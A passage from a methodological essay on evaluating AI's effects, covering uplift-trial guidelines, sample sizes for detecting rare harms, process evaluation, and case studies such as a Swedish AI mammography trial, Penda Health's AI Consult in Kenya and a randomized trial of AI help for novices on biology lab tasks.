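The 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions. Before a trial, researchers should write down their theory of change and the ways it might fail, choose one primary outcome, register their plan publicly, and measure participants' experience with AI. During the trial, they should give the control group the same interface without the AI and track who uses the AI. Their main analysis should compare participants by assigned group, regardless of whether they used the AI, and a secondary analysis should adjust for partial use. They should report harms in both groups, including differences that are not statistically significant.

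The most demanding guideline concerns the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. Most fields accept a p-value below 0.05. Under the guidelines, researchers should have p < 0.005 before making a new causal claim about AI, but they can use a looser threshold for direct replications and very large preregistered studies.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and each study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect. They will detect 80 true effects. At the 0.05 threshold, 45 of the 900 false claims will also pass, so 36 percent of the positive findings (45 of 125) will be wrong. At 0.005, four or five false claims will pass, and about 5 percent of positive findings will be wrong.

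A study that uses a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 needs about 70 percent more participants to have the same chance of detecting a true effect. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier evidence is lacking. Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 100 people per group at the 0.05 threshold and about 170 at 0.005. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total, so most uplift studies are probably too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 at the stricter threshold.

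The threshold protects against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but in safety work, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. If volunteers with AI do better on a dangerous task and the p-value is 0.03, a developer shouldn't report that it found no uplift. Under the guidelines, such evidence would be "suggestive", and researchers would publish the effect size with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A developer that wants to claim there is no meaningful uplift has to show that the whole interval lies below a limit it set in advance. If the limit is 10 percentage points, an interval from −3 to 13 doesn't support that claim.

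The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. It names the population and task, the AI access that researchers assigned, the size of the change with its interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the study period, and ends by saying that any wider claim needs more evidence. A Swedish trial of breast screening fits it well. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on software that decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find cancers. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In the template, the result reads roughly as follows:

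Among women attending breast screening in Sweden, those assigned to AI-supported reading had an interval cancer rate 0.88 times that of those assigned to standard double reading without AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), measured until the next screening or for two years. Claims about other software or countries need more evidence.

This trial is also a program evaluation, because AI-supported screening is a program and the researchers estimated its effect. Program evaluation is therefore a purpose that a trial can serve, and the guidelines' remark that it is often less rigorous than a trial confuses that purpose with a method.

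The remark also steers readers away from program evaluation work they may need. The guidelines recommend a strong quasi-experiment when a trial is impossible, but they do not cover such designs, which program evaluators have written about since Campbell. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI research.

### Contaminated controls, changing skills and aging results

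Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 experts in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse, and three were never expected to be published. Only one expert worked at an AI company, so the interviews probably miss problems that arise inside developers.

One problem is contamination, which occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. An expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose access to a model raises success on a task from 20 to 40 percent, but a quarter of the control group cheats and benefits just as much. The control group's success rate will be 25 percent, and the measured uplift will be 15 points instead of 20. In a study of misuse, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

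Researchers can block AI websites, hand out restricted laptops, monitor what participants do, or schedule the groups at different times. Some also offer an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty so researchers can exclude their data. But excluding them can introduce bias, because the people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, and without them the control group will look more able than it was. Researchers should therefore also publish the comparison of all participants as assigned.

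It's also increasingly unclear what a control group without AI represents, since search engines and office software now include AI. If the decision is whether to release a new model, the relevant alternative may be the best model that anyone can already download. But comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total change, which one expert called a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each add 4 points, each study will find only a small increase, although the total gain is 20 points. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for shared conventions on which comparisons to make. A developer could report both the gain over existing models and the gain over a fixed starting point.

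Uplift may also depend on participants' skill with AI. One interviewee said that a novice might show little uplift today but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience beforehand, balance the groups on it, or train everyone. The best choice depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A study of untrained novices estimates what people can do with the model now, but a developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what people could do after years of practice. Another expert complained that people often conflate present and future ability.

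Results also become outdated as new models appear. When reviewers ask how a newer model would have done, researchers would have to recruit new participants to repeat a human study, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark. Shared libraries of tasks would shorten the preparation and make studies easier to compare. AI agents could try out a study's tasks and reveal faults before people take part. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several complementary studies, along with forecasts when the technology is moving faster than the research.

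None of this shortens the wait for outcomes that take years to appear. In the Swedish trial, women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of the software. A clinic offered a later version could ask the supplier to run both versions on the same stored mammograms. If the new version does at least as well for every group of women, the trial's result is a more credible guide to its effects, though radiologists might still respond to it differently.

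Such a check is possible only if researchers name the version they tested. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 trials, lists the algorithm version among the details that researchers consistently under-reported. Updates are also common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received software updates.

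### What health-care trials have measured

Medicine has more outcome trials of AI than most fields. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials of AI in real care and classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative.

That tally is less encouraging than it sounds. "Positive" refers to the main outcome each trial's researchers chose, and several chose a measure of engagement or process instead of patients' health. The reviewers rated 16 trials at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk. The median follow-up was about 12 weeks, so long-term safety remains unknown.

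Some of the neutral trials are more informative. In Denmark, software that listened to emergency calls detected 85 percent of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognized 93.7 percent and those without alerts 90.5 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Dispatchers without alerts already missed fewer than one in ten arrests, so even perfect software could have added little. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers ignoring alerts, which may also be right. In an American trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, AI found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as the standard method did, but clinicians accepted only 22.1 percent of the alerts, and measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

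There is even less evidence on harm. Jain and colleagues reviewed ten studies of AI decision support in primary care. Only two were trials of outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. One tested SupportPrim, the Norwegian physiotherapy tool. The other involved 184 children with asthma, of whom 12 percent had flare-ups with the AI tool and 15 percent without it. The interval for the odds ratio was 0.37 to 1.96, so the tool might have cut the odds of a flare-up by more than half or almost doubled them. Jain and colleagues add that researchers "rarely prespecified or quantified" harms such as false alarms, unnecessary diagnoses, false reassurance and overreliance on the software.

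*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 11 studies. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. The two reviews share four studies, so their conclusions aren't independent. Three of the shared studies are randomized trials, which Jain and colleagues rated as raising "some concerns" about bias but Naye and colleagues rated at high risk.

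Researchers can do better without much extra work. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, a protocol for a trial with heart surgery patients, defines AI errors in advance, such as giving no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication. An independent board will review safety data after a quarter, half and three quarters of the planned patients have joined.

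Reports from clinics and manufacturers can reveal unexpected harms, but they don't show how often harm occurs. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports about machine-learning devices, and 16 percent of those reports described actual harm. That is a share of reports, not of patients, and nobody knows how many uses went unreported.

### How many cases a rare harm takes

A trial may be too small to detect a harm even when researchers look for it carefully. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for randomized trials, warns that trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. Two calculations show why.

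The first applies when no harm occurs. If each case carries a probability *p* of harm and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of such a result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* after zero events in *n* cases is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials.

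Suppose a developer tests a safeguard on 1,000 dangerous conversations and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If users have a million such conversations a year, that means up to 3,000 failures.

A second calculation applies when evaluators compare two groups. The number of cases needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

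where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates of harm. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, the answer is about 235,000 cases per arm. Evaluators would then expect only about 24 harms in one arm and 47 in the other.

| Rate of harm | Cases without any harm needed to put the upper bound at this rate | Cases per arm needed to tell this rate from double |
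|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 23,500,000 |

Detecting smaller effects requires far more cases. Evaluators would need about 3.5 million cases per arm to detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8 in 10,000. Using the stricter threshold of p < 0.005 would raise the 235,000 cases to about 400,000.

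The Swedish trial illustrates the problem for a much more common harm. It randomized 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 20 percent would count as no worse, and the result only just met that standard. If the observed difference is the true one, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it, roughly 11 times as many as this one had.

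A large chatbot company could collect 470,000 conversations in a day and still miss harms, because they often happen after the user has closed the chat, where the company can't see them. When a study reports zero adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If evaluators would notice only half of all harms, recording none in n conversations gives an upper bound on the rate of harm of 6/n instead of 3/n.

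The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. Ten thousand conversations with 100 people contain much less information than one conversation each with 10,000 people. After someone publishes a jailbreak, thousands of attempts can succeed in one afternoon, and the previous month's clean record is no longer good evidence about the risk.

### What intermediate outcomes can stand in for

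Evaluators can use smaller samples if they measure something that happens earlier and more often than the harm itself. For example, if a new filter cuts the success rate of red-team attacks from 20 to 10 percent, about 200 attacks per arm are enough to detect the change. Detecting a change in a rare injury takes hundreds of thousands of cases.

An intermediate outcome is most useful for ruling a program out. If a safeguard can work only by alerting a reviewer, and reviewers never see the alerts, evaluators can conclude that it doesn't work without waiting for injury figures. A good intermediate result is less conclusive because a later step can still fail, as it did when clinicians ignored most alerts about missing diagnoses. To substitute an intermediate outcome for the final one, evaluators need evidence that changing the intermediate outcome changes the final one, and that the program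 doesn't affect the final outcome in any other important way. A warning that makes users more careful doesn't meet the second condition if it also drives some of them to a more dangerous chatbot.

Reported awareness is a particularly distant substitute for a measured reduction in harm. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that warns people about worrying chatbot behavior. In a two-week field study, nearly all of the 45 users said it had made them more aware of possible harms, but changes in their trust and behavior were more varied. Even if none of the 45 had come to serious harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 15 on the rate of such harm.

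*First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm itself. It includes a randomized study in which 101 physicians gave 606 responses to medical cases, and its scoring counts both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something necessary. The scores still reflect the harm experts expect a response to cause, which may never reach a patient if a pharmacist catches the mistake. Such scores are good for comparing two ways of working, but evaluators would need patient data to convert them into a number of injuries.

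Frequent minor harms can also be a poor guide to rare severe ones. A filter that stops unskilled attackers will sharply reduce the number of successful attacks. But if the few skilled attackers can still get through, and they are the ones capable of causing mass casualties, the filter has hardly reduced the most serious risk.

### Why nobody can run the trial for a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm poses obstacles beyond sample size. Researchers can't let some attackers use an unprotected model to see how many people die. A disaster that affects everyone would leave no comparison group, and even one catastrophe would be too many. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. After three years without one, the rule of three, applied to years instead of cases, still gives an upper bound of one catastrophe a year.

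Evaluators can run trials on small parts of the path to such a harm. But one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Suppose 55 volunteers with AI access, half the participants in a study of median size, attempt a harmless version of an attack and all fail. The upper bound on their chance of success is still about 5.5 percent. If ten real attackers a year each had that chance, one would succeed about every two years. To bring the bound down to one success in a thousand years, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers who all failed, and they would still have to assume that attackers are no more capable than the volunteers.

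## Process evaluation and the reasons behind a result

When an outcome evaluation finds that a safeguard made no difference, the company that owns it still doesn't know whether to repair or abandon it. A process evaluation, which studies how people delivered, used and responded to a program, can help with that decision.

### What evaluators collect, and when

*Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the UK Medical Research Council's guidance on such studies. The guidance covers how staff implemented the program, the mechanisms through which it caused any change, and the context. The table applies these to the online pharmacy described earlier, where pharmacists check an AI model's answers before customers see them.

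| Subject | What the pharmacy would ask | Where it could look |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How many answers did pharmacists check, and how carefully? | Logs, and observation of some checks |
| Reach | Which customers received a checked answer? | Customer records |
| Use | Did customers read the answer before taking the medicine? | A follow-up survey |
| Response | Did a correction change what they did, or did the wait send them to another website? | Interviews |
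| Context | Did a staff shortage or a flu outbreak affect the checks? | Staff schedules and interviews |

No evaluation can cover everything, so Moore and colleagues advise choosing a few questions and answering them well. Evaluators can list the assumptions in the theory of change and study those with the least evidence. It often helps to collect basic figures from every site but interview and observe people at only a few, chosen to differ in ways that might matter. Evaluators should also collect data more than once, because staff may fix early problems.

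The evaluators' role depends on the stage of the work. In a pilot, they should report problems as they find them so that staff can improve the program. In the main trial, they should ideally hold back, because otherwise their feedback becomes part of the program being tested, and other sites won't have it. This rule is hard to follow with a safeguard, since an evaluator who sees dangerous requests getting through can't wait for the final report. Moore and colleagues recommend agreeing at the outset on how evaluators will pass on what they find. For a safeguard, that agreement should specify which problems they must report at once.

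To connect process data with outcomes, analysts work out how much of the program people received and check whether results were better where delivery was better. That comparison can mislead in the same way as a per-protocol analysis, because sites that deliver a program well may differ in other respects. The guidance also recommends analyzing the process data before anyone knows the trial's result, where possible, because someone who already knows that a program failed can easily find a reason in the interviews.

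In a Welsh exercise scheme, health professionals referred patients to classes at local leisure centers. Staff were supposed to use motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change, but they did it badly. Evaluators analyzed interviews before the trial results came in, and these suggested that patients drew motivation from one another instead. The trial then found that physical activity had increased and that changes in motivation explained the increase. If the Welsh government had seen only the outcome data, it might have credited the counseling.

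### Four combinations of delivery and outcome

Moore and colleagues point out that a program sometimes succeeds despite poor delivery, so theory failure and implementation failure are only two of four possible diagnoses.

| | Outcome improved relative to the counterfactual | Outcome did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff delivered the program** | The theory has passed a test | Theory failure: change the design |
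| **Staff did not deliver the program** | Something else produced the improvement: find out what | Implementation failure: fix delivery and test again |

Suppose the company with the coding agent randomly assigns half of its software projects to the rule that an engineer must read every payment change in full. After six months, projects with the rule have as many payment errors as the others. If engineers read only 31 percent of the changes in full, the company has learned little about whether reading prevents errors. If they read 95 percent, the company has reason to doubt that it does. Perhaps most errors come from the way two systems interact, which nobody can see by reading one change.

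Suppose errors fell by a third even though engineers read only 31 percent of the changes. The improvement could have come from the delay before approval, which gave automatic tests time to finish, rather than from the engineers' review. If so, the company could get the same benefit for less money by using a timed delay instead.

Delivery can be partial, so the company should decide before the trial how much reading counts as delivery. It should also check whether engineers on the other projects began reading changes in full, since this contamination would hide the benefit of a good rule.

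A result belongs in the right-hand column of the table only if the trial was also precise enough to detect a worthwhile improvement. If the trial was too small for that, its result doesn't belong in any of the four cells, however good the process data are.

The table also applies to human uplift studies, where the "program" is access to AI and the "improvement" is success that safety researchers hope not to see. If volunteers with access to a model do no better than those without it, the developer needs to know whether they used it, because if they didn't, the result doesn't show that the model is safe.

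### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) collected unusually rich process data of this kind. They tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. Their 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble a procedure for making a virus. The researchers chose low-risk tasks and materials. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

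The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a control group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

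The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent) did so. Chance could easily produce this difference, or a much larger one. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

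The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than anyone had predicted. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The null result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless to novices.

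Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got in four of the tasks, which they divided into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The exception was the final step of a task that involved assembling DNA.

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who has reached the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end. The first step is also only a participant's own report of having begun. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI access helped at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helped people get further in the tasks, but not that it helped them finish.

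In the cell culture task, participants had to keep cells alive and growing. Hong and colleagues first compared all participants by assigned group (intention-to-treat), then only those who met the attendance requirement of roughly 35 sessions (per-protocol).

| Cell culture task | AI group succeeded | Control group succeeded | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
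| Those who attended enough | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

Only the second comparison is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Subtracting one row from the other shows that the second leaves out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the control group, and that two people in each excluded group had succeeded. The exclusions were therefore almost even, and the difference grew mainly because it was no longer diluted by people who had left early, most of whom had failed.

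That makes serious bias less likely, but the result is still weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, far above the 0.005 that the new guidelines for AI trials recommend for a new causal claim. They also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 19 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95⁴). "Per-protocol" here refers mostly to attendance, so the analysis includes people who came to every session but barely used the AI.

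The usage logs rule out the possibility that the null result came from people ignoring the models. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and only two of its 77 members never used the tools, both because they left within 48 hours. Contamination was also low. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments that models process), and 40 percent of the group never uploaded an image. Yet heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose–response relation, in which more use brings more success.

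That reading is too confident. Participants whose use was one standard deviation heavier had estimated odds of success 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. These figures are consistent with both a strong relation and none. Participants also chose their own level of use. If those who were struggling asked the most questions, heavy use would be associated with failure even if every answer helped.

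The best-supported explanation for why the models didn't help more is that they gave poor advice on the DNA task. Transcripts show that they often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. The ordering data also support this explanation, since the AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the control group but ordered the correct ones at a similar rate. But only an experiment could show how many more people would have finished with correct advice.

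Other explanations are more speculative. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that beginners learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the control group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. The models may have been unable to teach what the tasks required, or four hours of training may have been too little for participants to learn to use them well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A later trial could do so by giving a random half of the AI group much more training.

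The distinction matters for safety. If the models lacked the ability, a test of the next model might show that it has it. If the participants lacked skill with AI, the danger could grow as people get used to it, even without a new model.

The AI group also received new models during the 39-day trial, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore describes a changing set of models. The newest date from August 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Evaluators could check whether a finding still holds by giving a current model the participants' own questions from the DNA task. If it picked the right supplies, the obstacle that the transcripts revealed would be gone.

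Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial may have made the work too easy in one respect, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

The AI group in that trial used the models readily. In ordinary workplaces, getting people to use a tool is often the main difficulty, but researchers seldom study it directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 recent papers on introducing AI decision support into health care. Twenty-two reported what clinicians and others thought about such systems, and only three tested whether a system was feasible in practice.

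Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is an exception because researchers have studied several versions of its assistant, AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to check their notes for mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* is effectively a process evaluation, though it isn't called one. It examined why clinicians did or didn't ask for advice, combining system data on consultations between February and October 2024 with data from 42 staff members.

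Two safety reviews of early use reached different conclusions. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of encounters, and 67 of them appeared in the clinicians' final notes. At a true rate of 7.8 percent, the chance of finding none in 100 random cases is about 1 in 3,000, so the reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. The second study also found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of encounters.

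Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It shows a green mark if all is well, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians.

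The main process measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with some part of the care still rated red by the tool. The software also ran silently for the control group, so the researchers knew how often it would have warned those clinicians. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them, a clear implementation failure.

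Penda's staff sat in on consultations to learn why. They found that the system had slowed under heavy use, so advice arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate with a ranking against their peers. The AI group's rate fell to 20 percent, while the control group's stayed at about 40 percent.

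Outside doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction, following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The timing suggests that coaching made the tool work, but other explanations are possible because nobody randomized the coaching. The faster software arrived during the first month, and clinicians were gaining experience throughout. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap (for treatment errors, −3.0 to 11.1 percent in the first month and 6.8 to 18.3 percent afterward). Penda could have separated the effect of coaching from the effects of practice and speed by first coaching clinicians at a random half of the clinics.

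Penda's managers also used the process data to improve the program while it ran, which the Medical Research Council's guidance recommends against in a main trial. That was good management, but the later figures therefore apply to AI Consult together with an energetic team of coaches, and a clinic that buys only the software should expect weaker results.

The study has other limits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. The reviewing doctors judged written records, so fuller notes alone could have made a clinician's care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the control group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

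In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

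After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted figure favors the AI group and the raw one doesn't, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the analysis included 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and at another 401 and 1,088. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect where people were treated. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not show a benefit, though it couldn't rule out a modest one.

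The process data show where the benefit might have been lost. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 716 cases. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to know how it performs under routine conditions.

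Patients might have benefited if Penda's coaching had continued, but the two studies can't be combined to show this. They measured different outcomes, and they broadly agree on the one they shared. In the trial, too, experts gave the AI group better ratings for notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. It has not been shown that these better plans made patients healthier. Some specific decisions also showed no sign of change. Among patients with a fever, for example, 76 percent in the AI group and 79 percent in the control group received antibiotics.

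The per-protocol analysis can't settle the matter, because it gave the same odds ratio as the intention-to-treat analysis. It excluded only 33 control patients and did not take into account whether clinicians followed the advice. As in the laboratory trial, a reader has to find out which protocol "per-protocol" refers to.

Earlier exposure to the tool may also have narrowed the gap. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, and in that study clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Any of them who joined the trial's control group would have kept those habits.

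In the four-way table, the trial falls between implementation failure, because clinicians often disregarded good advice, and no diagnosis, because treatment failures were too rare for a precise answer. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The title fairly describes the experts' ratings but leaves out that the main outcome was null.

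### Description or statistical power

If large trials so often end in uncertainty, researchers might do better to stop aiming for statistical significance. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day biology procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the other five. Randomly shuffling those ten results between the two groups would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

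Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their pilot was too small to show an effect. They argue that a formal hypothesis test does not make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI, and they consider these observations as important an outcome as the success rate. They add that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from these studies.

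Romero-Severson and colleagues' own observations show what this approach can offer. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers concluded that beginners are vulnerable at the point where they have to operate a machine. They suggested that models could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, a safeguard that no success rate would have led them to.

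The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports their case. It was 15 times as large, yet most of what it revealed still came from transcripts, logs and partial progress. But much of that evidence, such as the AI group's progress through the steps, was informative only because a control group showed how far people got without AI.

Researchers who find an explanation in their data afterward also need to test it on different data. A close record of ten people contains hundreds of details, and some will differ between the groups by chance. The proposed safeguard, for example, assumes that novices who can't get equipment instructions from a model will be stuck, yet participants in the larger trial relied heavily on YouTube, where they could watch someone use a similar machine. The refusal might barely slow an attacker while annoying many students. A developer could find out by randomly giving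 novices either a model that refuses or one that doesn't, and timing both groups on a harmless task.

Researchers who abandon hypothesis tests still need enough participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the AI group should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, that means 100 people, to see successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. But 100 people give only a 63 percent chance of seeing even one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 95 percent chance, researchers would need about 300.

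The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody needs a go-or-no-go answer. Developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, and they cite uplift studies when they do. A developer can learn a lot about the best place to put a safeguard by carefully observing ten volunteers, but if it wants to announce that its model gives no meaningful help, it needs a trial large enough to have detected such help.

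Individual accounts have similar strengths and limits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have missed the defect. Her account suggests that the tool may be most valuable for rare, serious conditions, a benefit that an average across thousands of coughs and fevers would hide. It can't show how often the tool helps in this way, or how often its bad advice does harm. Researchers could use the account to form a prediction about referrals and test that prediction in a new trial.

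The Medical Research Council's guidance offers a way to keep rich description without being misled by it. Evaluators report whether they analyzed the process data before they knew the outcome, to generate hypotheses, or afterward, to explain it, so that readers can be more cautious about the later explanations. Some evaluators publish their questions in advance. *Study protocol for a process evaluation of a cluster randomised controlled trial* sets out the questions for an Irish trial that aimed to reduce inappropriate prescribing. An AI developer could do the same before an uplift study, for instance by predicting which step novices will get stuck on and what they will then ask the model.

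Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose running one or more large studies to identify exactly where AI helps beginners, then turning those moments into a benchmark that developers can run on every new release. The benchmark would be far cheaper than another eight weeks in a laboratory. But it would measure a model's answers to questions that earlier users asked, and people may ask a better model different questions. Developers would still need an occasional study with new participants to check that a higher score means more help.

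## Realist evaluation and differences between settings

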